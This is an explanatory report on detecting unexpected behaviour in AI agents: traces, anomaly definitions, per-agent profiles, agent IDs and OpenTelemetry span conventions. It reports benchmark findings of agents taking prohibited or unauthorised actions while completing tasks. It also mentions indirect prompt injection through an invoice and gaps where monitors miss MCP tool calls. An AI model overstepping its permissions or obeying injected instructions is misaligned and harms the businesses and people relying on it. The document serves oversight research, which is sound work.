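# Detecting unexpected behaviour in AI agents, and whether one alert standard can serve different agents

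## What agent monitoring is, and why "unexpected" depends on the agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Agent monitoring means recording those actions, noticing when they depart from what the operators expect or allow, warning someone who can act, and limiting what the agent can do until the departure is explained. It borrows from older practices such as server monitoring and network intrusion detection, but agents pose an added difficulty because they work out their steps during a task, rather than repeating steps a programmer wrote, as a payroll program does. Two good runs of the same task can therefore look quite different.

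Companies seem to be adopting agents faster than they are learning to supervise them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported mature governance for them.

### The parts of an agent

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an agent system as having at least one generative AI model and scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which on its own can only take in and produce text. The scaffolding turns some of that text into actions by running tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database or send a payment. Most useful agents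 also hold credentials, the passwords and keys with which the tools identify themselves to other systems. These credentials limit what an agent can actually do, regardless of its instructions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes step by step how the company's software-writing agent, Codex, carries out a run. The software around the model first assembles the prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, notes on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This loop can repeat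 hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user, such as "I added the file you asked for", and the run ends.

The real output of a software agent is often the files it changed during a run, so someone who reads only its final message learns little about what it did. Monitoring therefore starts from the trace, the ordered record of model calls, tool calls, inputs, results and times.

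### From record to response

First, software records the trace. A detector, which may be a program or a person, then compares the trace with some expectation and notes a finding. An alert sends the finding to a person or system that can act on it, and the response may range from requiring human approval to revoking the agent's credentials.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs a small version of this chain around its coding agent, Copilot. A firewall checks each web address that the agent tries to reach against a list of permitted ones. If the address is not on the list, the firewall blocks the request, and a warning appears in the pull request (the proposed code change) with the address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub says the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover tools that reach the agent through the Model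 Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Bolin describes the same limit in Codex, where the restrictions on the command-line tool do not extend to MCP tools. Every part of a monitoring chain can therefore work as intended while some of the agent's actions fall outside it.

Researchers divide this chain into slightly different stages. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of how to operate and maintain agent systems, lists four phases: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis (finding the step that made a run go wrong) and resolution. Alerting is not a separate phase; the survey mentions notifying an engineer as one way to resolve a problem. That suits a company whose own engineers look after the agent, but it fits less well when the system that needs the warning belongs to somebody else, such as the bank that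 receives the agent's payment orders.

### Two agents and the same hour

Two invented agents illustrate the problem. The invoice agent pays a company's suppliers. It opens each invoice with its purchase order and delivery note, checks that the three documents agree, and submits the payment. It processes about ten invoices an hour and has credentials for the accounting system and the bank's payment service. The maintenance agent keeps the same company's software up to date. It has credentials for the code repositories, and it searches the code, replaces outdated components, runs tests and proposes changes to a human reviewer.

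One Tuesday, between ten and eleven, each of them reads 400 files, installs a software package (ready-made code that other people publish) and contacts a web address it has never contacted before.

This hour of activity is normal for the maintenance agent. To replace a component, it has to find every place in the code that uses the old one, which can easily mean searching hundreds of files. The package is the replacement, and the new address is where its publisher hosts it. GitHub's default list of permitted addresses includes the package registries of twelve programming languages so that the agent can download what a project needs.

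The invoice agent would normally take more than thirteen hours to read 400 files. Paying an invoice requires no new software, and the agent has to reach only two services, both already known. Together, the three events look like the early part of a theft, in which the agent gathers documents, fetches a program and sends the documents somewhere.

Either reading could be wrong. An auditor may have asked for a check of last year's invoices, and the maintenance agent's package may be a malicious copy with one letter changed in its name. The current task also matters, because opening 400 files would be strange even for the maintenance agent if someone had asked it to correct a spelling mistake. The agent's origin matters too, meaning who built and operates it and which model and software it runs on. Bolin explains that Codex loads instructions written for the particular model. An operator who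 swaps the model may therefore change the instructions too, and with them perhaps the number of files the agent opens for the same job. NIST asked developers how risks and controls vary with the model, the scaffolding, the tools and the use case.

Knowing the agent, the task and the tools may still not be enough to judge whether an action is unexpected. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses pairs of office tasks that share an agent role, tools and a business objective, and differ only in the facts that determine whether an action is permitted. In one pair, an accounts-payable supervisor asks for approval of an 86,400 payment. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. In one version the notice is already in force, so the agent should hold back, and in the other it takes effect later, so the agent should go ahead. If a trace shows that the agent approved the payment,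 the person or program judging it needs the notice and the date to tell which version it came from.

Across 12 models, agents took a prohibited action in 12% of the runs where they should have refrained. In a smaller follow-up, agents went ahead in 3.5% of runs when the records plainly denied permission and in 10.3% when the deciding evidence was missing, although four privacy tasks accounted for most of the cases where they acted without that evidence. Missing context seems to be a problem for the agent as well as for whoever monitors it.

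### Anomaly, violation, fault, attack and harm

The terms for what monitoring might catch are used loosely, but they describe different things, each of which can occur without the others. An anomaly is behaviour that differs from what one would expect of a particular agent on a particular task. A violation breaks a stated rule, whether or not it is unusual. A fault is a breakdown or defect in part of the system. An attack is a deliberate attempt by someone to use the agent for their own ends. Harm is actual loss or damage.

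Suppose the invoice agent opens forty old invoices before paying one small bill, because the supplier has changed its name and the agent is tracing the old one through the archive. The agent is allowed to read the archive, and it pays the right company, so this is only an anomaly. Every working day since the company deployed it, the maintenance agent has installed packages without first opening a ticket. The packages are fine, but company policy requires the ticket, and nobody put that policy into the agent's instructions. This is a violation, but no statistic about the agent's past would reveal it because the behaviour is completely normal for that agent.

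A fault occurs alone when the exchange-rate service times out, as it does most weeks, and the invoice agent tries again a minute later and pays the correct sum. An attack occurs alone when a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice for any AI that reads it to change the supplier's bank details (a technique known as indirect prompt injection), and the agent ignores it. Harm occurs alone when the agent pays a genuine, approved invoice in advance and the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering.

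Real incidents usually mix these, which can mislead. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers users' questions correctly while carrying out hidden commands from a poisoned document, so the attack produces no visible fault. A violation can also occur without an attacker. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which studies agents given vague instructions for managing computer systems, has a separate scoring category for runs in which the agent deletes a neighbouring object that nobody authorised it to touch. NIST likewise distinguishes hostile data and planted backdoors from a model that pursues the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with it.

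### Defining anomalies by task success

In their 2025 AgentOps survey, Wang and colleagues broaden an earlier definition of an anomaly from a study called *Who&When*, which looks for the single step that made a run fail. Let σ be the whole run, f(σ) = 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and g(σ, i) the same run with step i replaced by a normal step. Step i is the anomalous one if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, meaning that repairing that step alone would have made the run succeed. Wang and colleagues consider this too narrow, because trouble can begin in the prompt before the run or come to light only in the result afterwards. They define an anomaly as any occurrence before, during or after execution that interrupts the task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively.

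They then sort anomalies by where they arise. Five kinds arise within one agent:

- reasoning anomalies, chiefly false statements that the model presents as fact
- planning anomalies, such as a plan that relies on a tool that does not exist
- action anomalies, such as a call to the wrong function
- memory anomalies, as when an early instruction drops out of the limited text that the model can take in
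- environment anomalies, such as a computer short of resources

Six more arise between agents: unclear task specifications and roles, security anomalies such as attacks on an agent or its messages, floods of messages, misplaced trust in what another agent sends, emergent behaviour that can't be attributed to any single agent, and stopping too early or never.

This is a useful catalogue for an engineer whose problem is that agents fail, but as a definition of unexpected behaviour it includes some correct behaviour and misses some rule-breaking. An agent that declines to approve the 86,400 while the lower limit is in force behaves correctly, yet it would meet the definition because it leaves its task undone. The definition would also miss an agent that skips a required check and then pays the right supplier, since that agent has finished its task. "Effectively" could be stretched to cover following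 rules, but then the whole definition would depend on how that word is interpreted.

A year later, much the same team came close to this point in *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026). *Agent System Operations* keeps the success-based definition but reworks the categories, and security anomalies now mean operations that violate a security policy, an access rule or an identity constraint. It also gives the example of a medical scheduling agent whose patient asks to keep the old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so the usual search for errors in the log finds nothing.

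Their own experiment measured separately whether an agent reached the right result and whether it got there safely. They ran 32 small office and computing tasks three times each, deliberately spoiled one decision in each of 72 of the 96 runs, and kept a permanent record of every change. Repairing the runs after they had ended raised the share with a correct final state from 25% to 99%. The share free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because a later correction could not undo an unsafe operation such as updating the wrong order. When a detector interrupted runs in progress, that share rose to 87.5%.

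Estimates of how often agents break a rule while completing a task vary widely. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success" and puts it at about 27% of successful runs for GPT-5 and 76% to 78% for a Mistral model. In *NOMOS* (2026), 52 of 239 successful runs on retail tasks contained a violation that the scoring had ignored. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 95% to 99% of successful runs on an airline test broke no rule, but that test compares the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change often fails the task as well. On a different test, the same paper found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs. Averaging these percentages would mean little because they come from different rules and different graders. The rate of violations among successful runs seems to depend a good deal on whether the rules concern the end state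 or the steps taken to reach it.

Attackers can cause an agent to behave unsafely while it still completes its task. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) planted a risk in every test case, and of the 4,461 runs that turned unsafe, 4,344 still completed the task. This suggests that completion is a poor sign of safety, though the figures don't estimate everyday behaviour because every case contained a planted risk.

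Counting violations instead of failures does not fully solve the problem. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the model that most reliably avoided forbidden actions, at 95.2%, ranked only 14th overall. People also disagree about what counts as a violation. For *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), readers reviewed every run that the graders had flagged. Of the 43 flagged runs with Claude Opus 5.5, they judged 15 to be clear harm and 3 to be grading errors, and left 25 in dispute.

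The rest of this report considers how an operator can tell that a given agent, with its own purpose and origin, is behaving unexpectedly on its current task, and whether the resulting warning can take the same form for every agent. These questions may well have different answers. The alert "This agent contacted an address outside its permitted list" could describe either the invoice agent or the maintenance agent, but a bank that receives it still has to know which agent it was and what that agent was supposed to be doing at the time.

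## Stating what a particular agent is expected to do

To identify an action as unexpected, a monitor must compare it with an expectation, which can come from four sources. The declared profile is a written statement of what the agent may do: its purpose, tools, data, destinations and limits. The current task is what someone has asked the agent to do now. The agent's own history shows how it has behaved so far, and the behaviour of similar agents shows how they do the same job.

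The four can lead to different conclusions about the invoice agent's 400 files. Its profile lets it read the invoice archive, so the reading breaks no rule. Its task that morning was to pay the day's invoices, which gave it no reason to open last year's. It had never before opened more than about fifty files in an hour, but similar agents at other companies may open hundreds every spring, when the auditors come. A monitor with only one of these to use would still produce an answer, but the answer would depend on which one it had.

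### Normal and intended behaviour

An agent's history and the behaviour of similar agents show only what agents have already done, whereas a profile or a task prescribes what an agent should do. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) draws this distinction for AI systems that make predictions or decisions. For example, developers may train a system to recommend treatments using data from several hospitals, but each hospital that uses it has its own protocols. A recommendation can therefore be accurate by the general standard but wrong for a particular hospital.

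Ordinary anomaly detection, such as a bank's search for credit card fraud, learns a model of normal behaviour from data and flags whatever fits it badly. Onnes argues that this won't work for intended behaviour, because it would produce another model of the same process, much like the one inside the monitored system. People have to set the expectations and write them down as what Onnes calls prescriptions. The monitor checks output against these prescriptions and has no standard of its own for what is good.

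A baseline learned from a faulty agent therefore treats the fault as normal. A detector trained on the maintenance agent's daily installations without a ticket would not flag the next one. Its first alert might well come after an engineer had corrected the agent's instructions and the agent began to open tickets.

Onnes offers no experiment and leaves open how to represent prescriptions in a form that a program can use. The paper's most practical suggestion comes from the study of social norms, where a norm has two parts: what someone should or should not do, and to whom and when that applies. "Open a ticket before installing a package" states only the first part. The company may want the rule to apply when the maintenance agent works on the live product, but not when it experiments in a throwaway copy. Some expectations are hard to write down at all. A bank may want its loan decisions to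 be fair, but Onnes points out that it is unclear what fairness would entail.

### The declared profile

Companies that use agents seem to want written profiles, or something close to them. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a company first needs an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent that lists its owner, developer, tools, inputs and outputs, expected behaviours, degree of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than its job requires.

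*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a similar agent card. Its list also includes whether a user or another agent started the agent, how long the agent should exist and how easily people can oversee it. The entry for the agent's goal covers both what the user specified and what the system appears to be achieving. Only the former belongs in a declared profile, since a monitor has to infer the latter from the trace.

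Profiles for the two example agents might look like this:

| Field | Invoice agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match a purchase order and a delivery note | Replace outdated components in the company's software |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of the software platform team |
| Origin | Bought from a vendor, which hosts it and chooses the model | Built in-house on an outside provider's model; the owner approves any change of version |
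| Who may set tasks | Accounts-payable staff | Engineers on the platform team |
| Tools | Read documents, compare documents, submit payments | Search and edit code, install packages, run tests, open tickets, propose changes |
| May read | Invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes, including the archive | Code repositories and tickets |
| May change | Payment records, but never a supplier's bank details | Its own working copy of the code, but never the live product |
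| Destinations | The accounting system and the bank's payment service | Code repositories, public package registries, and the publisher's site for a package named in a ticket |
| Limits | 20,000 per payment; 15 payments an hour | No installation before a ticket names the package |
| Needs human approval | Larger payments; invoices that do not match their documents | Every change, before it reaches the live product |
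| May start other agents | No | Yes, to run tests, with no more access than its own |
| Lifetime | Runs throughout office hours | One run per task |

In the Tuesday hour, the invoice agent violated its profile by installing the package and using the new address. It has no tool for installing packages, so the installation also suggests that something is wrong with the software around the model. Reading the 400 files was within the profile because nobody thought to limit reading. To judge the same events from the maintenance agent, a monitor has to look up the ticket. All three are allowed if a ticket names the package, but the installation is a violation if there is no ticket.

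The owner could add a limit of 60 files an hour to the invoice agent's profile. That would have caught the reading, but it would also produce an alert whenever an auditor asked for a legitimate check. A profile's usefulness depends on how well its author predicts what the job will involve.

An operator can use a profile to check an agent before deploying it. In 2026 the security company Exabeam, which calls such a profile a remit, released Praxen, an open-source tool that does this by comparing the agent's tools, permissions, memory and settings with the remit. Such a check could show that the invoice agent's credentials let it change bank details even though its profile forbids this, but not whether the agent will ever do so.

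### The current task

A profile has to cover everything the job may require, which is far more than any one task needs. The invoice agent may pay up to 20,000, but it should pay only 1,200 on an invoice for 1,200. The same applies to access. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes that an agent may open a system that the person who set the task never uses directly. To judge such access, a security team may need to know what the person asked for, whose permissions the agent used and how the action fitted the assignment.

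Most organisations don't seem to check at this level. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security, a vendor. Only 34.2% of their organisations evaluated an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action, while 37.6% reviewed it periodically and 21.3% relied on standing permissions. Of the respondents, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. The survey's report attributes this to a growing gap between what standing permissions allow and what a task needs. That is plausible, but one survey can't establish the cause, and without written profiles, respondents may have meant different things by "intended scope".

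The task is also the easiest of the four sources to corrupt. If a monitor counted the fraudster's hidden sentence in an invoice as part of the task, a change to the supplier's bank details would appear to be expected. The monitor therefore has to take the task from whoever is authorised to set it, not from what the agent reads afterwards. Authorised people make improper requests too, so a sensible rule is that a task can narrow the profile but never widen it. Under this rule, if an accounts clerk asks the invoice agent to update some bank details, the update is still a violation.

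### The agent's history and its peers

An agent's history shows habits that nobody would think to write in a profile, such as that the invoice agent opens about thirty files an hour or rarely retries a payment more than twice. Security teams have long kept such baselines for people, but behaviour that suggests a problem in a person may mean little in an agent. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at Exabeam, notes that activity at three in the morning is not suspicious in an agent, and that an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds during one task.

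Rarity alone is also a poor guide to whether behaviour is unexpected. Onnes observes that the more possibilities there are, the smaller the probability of each, so an unlikely case need not be an outlier. An agent that chooses its own steps will often produce an exact sequence of tool calls that nobody has seen before. A history of coarser facts, such as how many files it opened and which services it contacted, is more useful.

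Comparing an agent with similar agents can reveal a fault that its own history hides. If nine of a company's maintenance agents open tickets before they install packages and a tenth never has, the tenth stands out even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Deciding which agents count as similar is difficult. Agents with the same purpose may work under different rules at another company, and those with the same model and scaffolding may share the same fault. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that common components can bring common vulnerabilities. It also points to problems that appear only in groups. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a market.

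Companies differ in how well they think they can establish baselines for agents. Abnormal AI, a security company, surveyed 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. In its press release, Abnormal AI reports that 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, leaving about one in seven in between. IT Brew gives a slightly different figure, 43.6%, for those who had difficulty defining a baseline.

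Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile with these. About half of the respondents said their organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins, yet about 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Many of them may have been thinking of service accounts that run the same backup every night, although only about half said their organisations kept baselines for those accounts.

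Abnormal AI has an interest in the survey's result because it sells a product that monitors agents for unexpected behaviour, as Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026) describes. The survey also measures confidence rather than detection, so a team that had learned a faulty agent's habits perfectly could truthfully call itself very effective. Patricia Titus, a security officer at the company, explained the difficulty to IT Brew by saying that organisations lack a good inventory of their agents and need to decide who owns each one.

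### How origin changes what an operator can see

An in-house agent is the easiest to describe. The company that built the maintenance agent wrote its standing instructions, chose its tools and can keep its traces, so its engineers can draft a detailed profile and correct it when it proves wrong. They usually know least about the model, which comes from someone else.

When a company buys an agent, the vendor holds most of this information. *Visibility into AI Agents* calls an organisation that runs an agent and serves it to users a "deployer". The deployer, here the vendor, can in principle see everything that goes into and out of the agent, while a tool provider sees only the calls to its own service. The company that bought the invoice agent therefore depends on the vendor for the prompt, the model version and the full trace. Sometimes the vendor won't have the trace either, because some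 cloud providers offer business customers language models that keep no record of inputs and outputs. Those customers have good reasons to want this, but it makes a history harder to build. The company can still build a partial history from its accounting system, which records the documents the agent opens and the payments it submits.

An agent assembled from open-source parts poses almost the opposite problem. Its owner can read the code, but no vendor has stated how the combination should behave, and each part's documentation covers only that part. Anyone else is also unlikely to be monitoring the agent. Chan and colleagues note that a user can combine systems from different deployers, each of which seems too minor on its own for its deployer to monitor. The owner has to write the profile from scratch and run the agent to learn how it usually behaves.

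A website's operator can see only the requests that an outside agent sends to the site, not the agent's prompt, task, model or calls to other sites, and may not know that the visitor is an agent. The operator can apply the site's own rules, such as a maximum number of requests a minute, and compare the agent with other visitors, but cannot tell whether an order for forty printers is what the agent's user wanted.

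Different parties may also classify the same agent's origin differently. The company sees the invoice agent as a vendor's product, while the bank sees it as an outside agent that sends payment orders. The bank may know the history of those payments very well, but it never sees the purchase orders that explain them.

### New, short-lived and updated agents

A new agent has no history, so at first a monitor has to rely on the profile, the task and similar agents. Test runs can provide a little more information, but Chan and colleagues caution that testing before deployment does not account for users and deployers later connecting an agent to new tools, retraining its model on their own data or changing the scaffolding.

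Some agents exist too briefly to build up a history. A security chief at a software company told Help Net Security about AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see network traffic from such an agent but struggle to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for one job. Suppose the maintenance agent starts a helper that runs some tests and disappears after twenty seconds. The company can't learn that helper's normal behaviour, but it can learn the normal behaviour of all the helpers the maintenance agent has started for the same purpose, if it has a record of which agent started which. An operator can keep this record when its own scaffolding starts the helpers. This is much harder when an agent starts a copy of itself through an outside service, and *Visibility into AI Agents* said in 2024 that methods for determining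 when one agent had created another were lacking.

A model update can change an agent's behaviour even though the agent keeps the same name. The maintenance agent's ban on changing the live product applies whatever model it uses, so its profile is still complete after an update, but for a while it has little relevant history. Its owner knows when the model changes because nobody may change the version without approval. The invoice agent's vendor chooses the model, so unless the contract requires notice, the company may first learn of a change when its detector starts raising alerts.

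### Agent identifiers

A profile or a history is useful only if a monitor can attach it to the right agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems IDs, each with a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which are any information that could matter to someone dealing with the system. The ID can contain the attributes or link to them. It belongs to an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user, rather than to a whole product. Two instances of the same product can behave differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them.

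In the implementation that Chan and colleagues sketch, the identifier has the form *system:instance*. Every run of the invoice agent would share the system part and have an instance part of its own. If the underlying model changes, the system part should change too, which would at least tell the company that its vendor had switched models. For the attributes, the paper tentatively suggests three things:

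- a system card, which is the published documentation of the system
- a database of incidents associated with the system
- the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it has started

The ID would accompany each request that the agent sends to a service. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. A single forum could block the agent's access token, but the agent would keep spamming the others. With an ID, several forums could report the same instance to its deployer, who could investigate and shut it down.

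All this depends on the receiver being able to trust the ID. Someone might alter it in transit, forge one in a trusted organisation's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest existing remedies: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the output it accompanies. These remedies don't ensure that the attributes listed in the ID are accurate. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

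Even a genuine and accurate ID may not show what the agent should be doing. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find its maintenance history. The inspector would still need the flight plan to know whether the aircraft had gone off course. The attributes they suggest for deployers do not include the agent's current task. Their framework would allow the ID to include the agent's standing instructions, but these may contain sensitive information, and few companies would want to send their payment rules to every service their agent contacts. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear what information would justify refusing to deal with an AI system.

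It may be more practical to use the identifier to find someone who knows the task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A mapping from the global identifier to the local one would let the agent's home organisation confirm that the agent exists. The bank could ask the company in the same way whether the invoice agent had an approved invoice for a particular payment, without receiving the company's instructions.

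### Identity schemes since 2024

Work on identifying agents has advanced further than work on stating what to expect of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs verifiable identities, is established and has well-documented deployments in production. It also lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID among available services that help companies manage agents' identities and access. Version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, specifies an Agent Card that agents can use to discover one another and read basic information.

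Governments are taking similar steps. The US initiative on standards for AI agents began on 17 February 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Under Singapore's framework for agents, quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), organisations must extend identity management to agents to track each one's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. China's internet regulator has called for a central registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

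Of these, the declared capabilities come closest to a profile, but they would describe what an agent can do rather than what a particular company permits. An entry for the invoice agent might show that it can submit payments, but the limit of 20,000 and the ban on changing bank details would stay in internal files unless the company chose to share them.

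## Recording behaviour in a form that different monitors can read

A monitor needs a record of what an agent did before it can compare that behaviour with the agent's profile, task or history. The record can come from the agent's own software, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the operating system or network it runs on, or the services it contacts. Records from these sources overlap, but none is complete, and different companies may hold them.

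### Four places to record

The agent's software can give the fullest account because it runs the whole loop of model and tool calls, but someone first has to add instrumentation, which is code that records each step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, describes this work for an agent framework (ready-made code that many developers use to build agents) in its post *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). Engineers have to find where recording code can attach, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

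Some behaviour is easy to record. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from the database company Greptime, shows that one line of code can record a Python program's calls to OpenAI's models. Tool calls can take more work to record because builders often write their own tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says developers should instrument by hand any tool calls that automatic recording does not cover. An agent may therefore have called a tool even if the trace contains no such call. An attacker who controls the agent's software could also change what it records.

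A gateway is a server that forwards an agent's requests to models and tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one, in public preview, that records every model call and MCP tool call passing through it. The agent only needs a new address for its requests, so even a one-off script leaves a record. For a tool call, the record includes the identity behind it and whether the call completed, failed or was refused for breaking a policy. The gateway doesn't record anything that takes another route, such as a file that the maintenance agent reads on its own machine. The company also can't send the invoice agent's requests through a gateway unless the vendor lets it change the address.

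Recording in the operating system or network requires control of the machine but no help from the agent's builder. In 2026 OpenTelemetry announced version 1.0.0 of a recorder based on eBPF, a Linux feature for observing programs from inside the operating system. An operating-system record can show the files a program opened, the other programs it started and the addresses it contacted, but not what the agent was trying to do. If the traffic is encrypted, a network record usually contains the destination and the amount of data but not the contents.

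The service that an agent contacts can record every request it receives, even if the agent has no instrumentation. It can also record what happened next, which the agent's operator often can't see. In *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, an AI Engineer article based on a 2025 talk, Alex Volkov describes an agent that fails after gaining tools through MCP. Its developer can't tell whether the fault lies in the agent, the tool call or the remote server. However, the service may be unable to identify the caller. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, cites a security scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

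The hour on Tuesday, when both agents read 400 files, installed a package and contacted a new address, would leave different evidence in each place:

| Recording point | Invoice agent | Maintenance agent | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | The 400 reads, but perhaps not the installation, because the agent has no tool for it | All three events, as tool calls | The builder, which is the vendor for the invoice agent |
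| Gateway | The 400 reads, if the vendor routes them through it | Calls to the ticket system, but not commands on the agent's own machine | Whoever sets the agent's connections |
| Operating system or network | The installation and the new address | All three events, without the ticket that explains them | Whoever runs the machine |
| Service contacted | The 400 reads, at the accounting system; nothing unusual at the bank | The download, at the package's publisher | The owner of the service |

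The company that bought the invoice agent controls only the accounting system, so it would notice the reading but miss the installation. Having two records also allows comparison. If the vendor's operating-system record shows an installation that is missing from the agent's own trace, either the instrumentation has a gap or something other than the agent's normal tools installed the package.

### How a trace fits together

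Such comparisons are much easier if the records share a format. OpenTelemetry builds its format from spans. A span describes one operation and has a name, a start and end time, and a set of attributes, which are named facts such as the model or the tool used. It also includes the ID of its trace and usually the ID of the span that led to it, so software can arrange the spans of a run as a tree.

Teams that agree on spans can still use different names for what the spans contain. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, points out that two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions address this by naming common operations and their attributes.

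For an agent, the tree follows that loop. The software opens an `invoke_agent` span when the task starts and closes it when the agent has finished. Inside that span, each model call gets a `chat` span, and each tool call gets an `execute_tool` span that includes the tool's name. If the tool runs on an MCP server, the server can add its own span beneath the agent's.

A shortened trace of the invoice agent paying a bill of 1,200 might look like this, assuming that it reaches the bank through MCP:

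```
invoke_agent invoice-agent                 10:04:00 to 10:04:21
│   gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
│   gen_ai.provider.name = example-provider
│   gen_ai.agent.name = invoice-agent
│   gen_ai.agent.version = 3.2
│   gen_ai.conversation.id = conv-0417
│
├── chat model-a                           10:04:00 to 10:04:03
│     gen_ai.request.model = model-a
│     gen_ai.response.model = model-a-2026-08-30
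│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│
├── execute_tool read_documents            10:04:03 to 10:04:05
│     gen_ai.tool.name = read_documents
│     gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"invoice": "7731"}     (opt-in)
│
├── chat model-a                           10:04:05 to 10:04:08
│
├── execute_tool compare_documents         10:04:08 to 10:04:09
│     gen_ai.tool.name = compare_documents
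│     gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"match": true}            (opt-in)
│
├── chat model-a                           10:04:09 to 10:04:13
│
├── execute_tool submit_payment            10:04:13 to 10:04:17
│   │   gen_ai.tool.name = submit_payment
│   │   mcp.method.name = tools/call
│   │   gen_ai.tool.call.arguments =
│   │       {"invoice": "7731", "amount": 1200}            (opt-in)
│   │   gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"status": "accepted"}   (opt-in)
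│   │
│   └── tools/call submit_payment          (the bank's own span)
│
└── chat model-a                           10:04:17 to 10:04:21
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The two model attributes can differ because a program may request a model by a general name and receive a reply from a dated version of it. If the invoice agent's vendor moved to a new version without telling anyone, the change could show up in `gen_ai.response.model`, provided the vendor shared its traces. The provider's name is less reliable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes it as based on the best information available to the instrumentation, which may be wrong when one company's service passes requests to another company's model.

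The opt-in lines matter most to a detector, and instrumentation that follows the conventions leaves them out by default. Without them, the trace shows that the invoice agent submitted a payment but omits the amount, so no detector could check the limit of 20,000. A detector could count Tuesday's calls to `read_documents` but could not tell whether the agent was opening that day's invoices or last year's. The maintenance agent would be harder still to follow if it did all its work through one command-line tool, because searching the code and installing a package would both appear as `execute_tool run_command`, and only the arguments would distinguish them.

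### Version and status of the conventions

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, and according to Greptime, the group started with calls to language models and expanded later. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Version 1.41, current in May 2026, distinguished agents that run as a remote service from those that run inside the same program, and added a span for workflows that coordinate several agents.

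In June 2026, the project moved all of this out of its main conventions into a separate repository. Wang reports that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August, which leaves 1.41 as the last numbered version to define the conventions. An index entry for OpenTelemetry (2026) shows that the repository had 123 open issues 17 days after its creation, some presumably carried over. *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), a post by a security practitioner in Taiwan, still gave the status as "Development" on 8 October, which means that names and structures may change.

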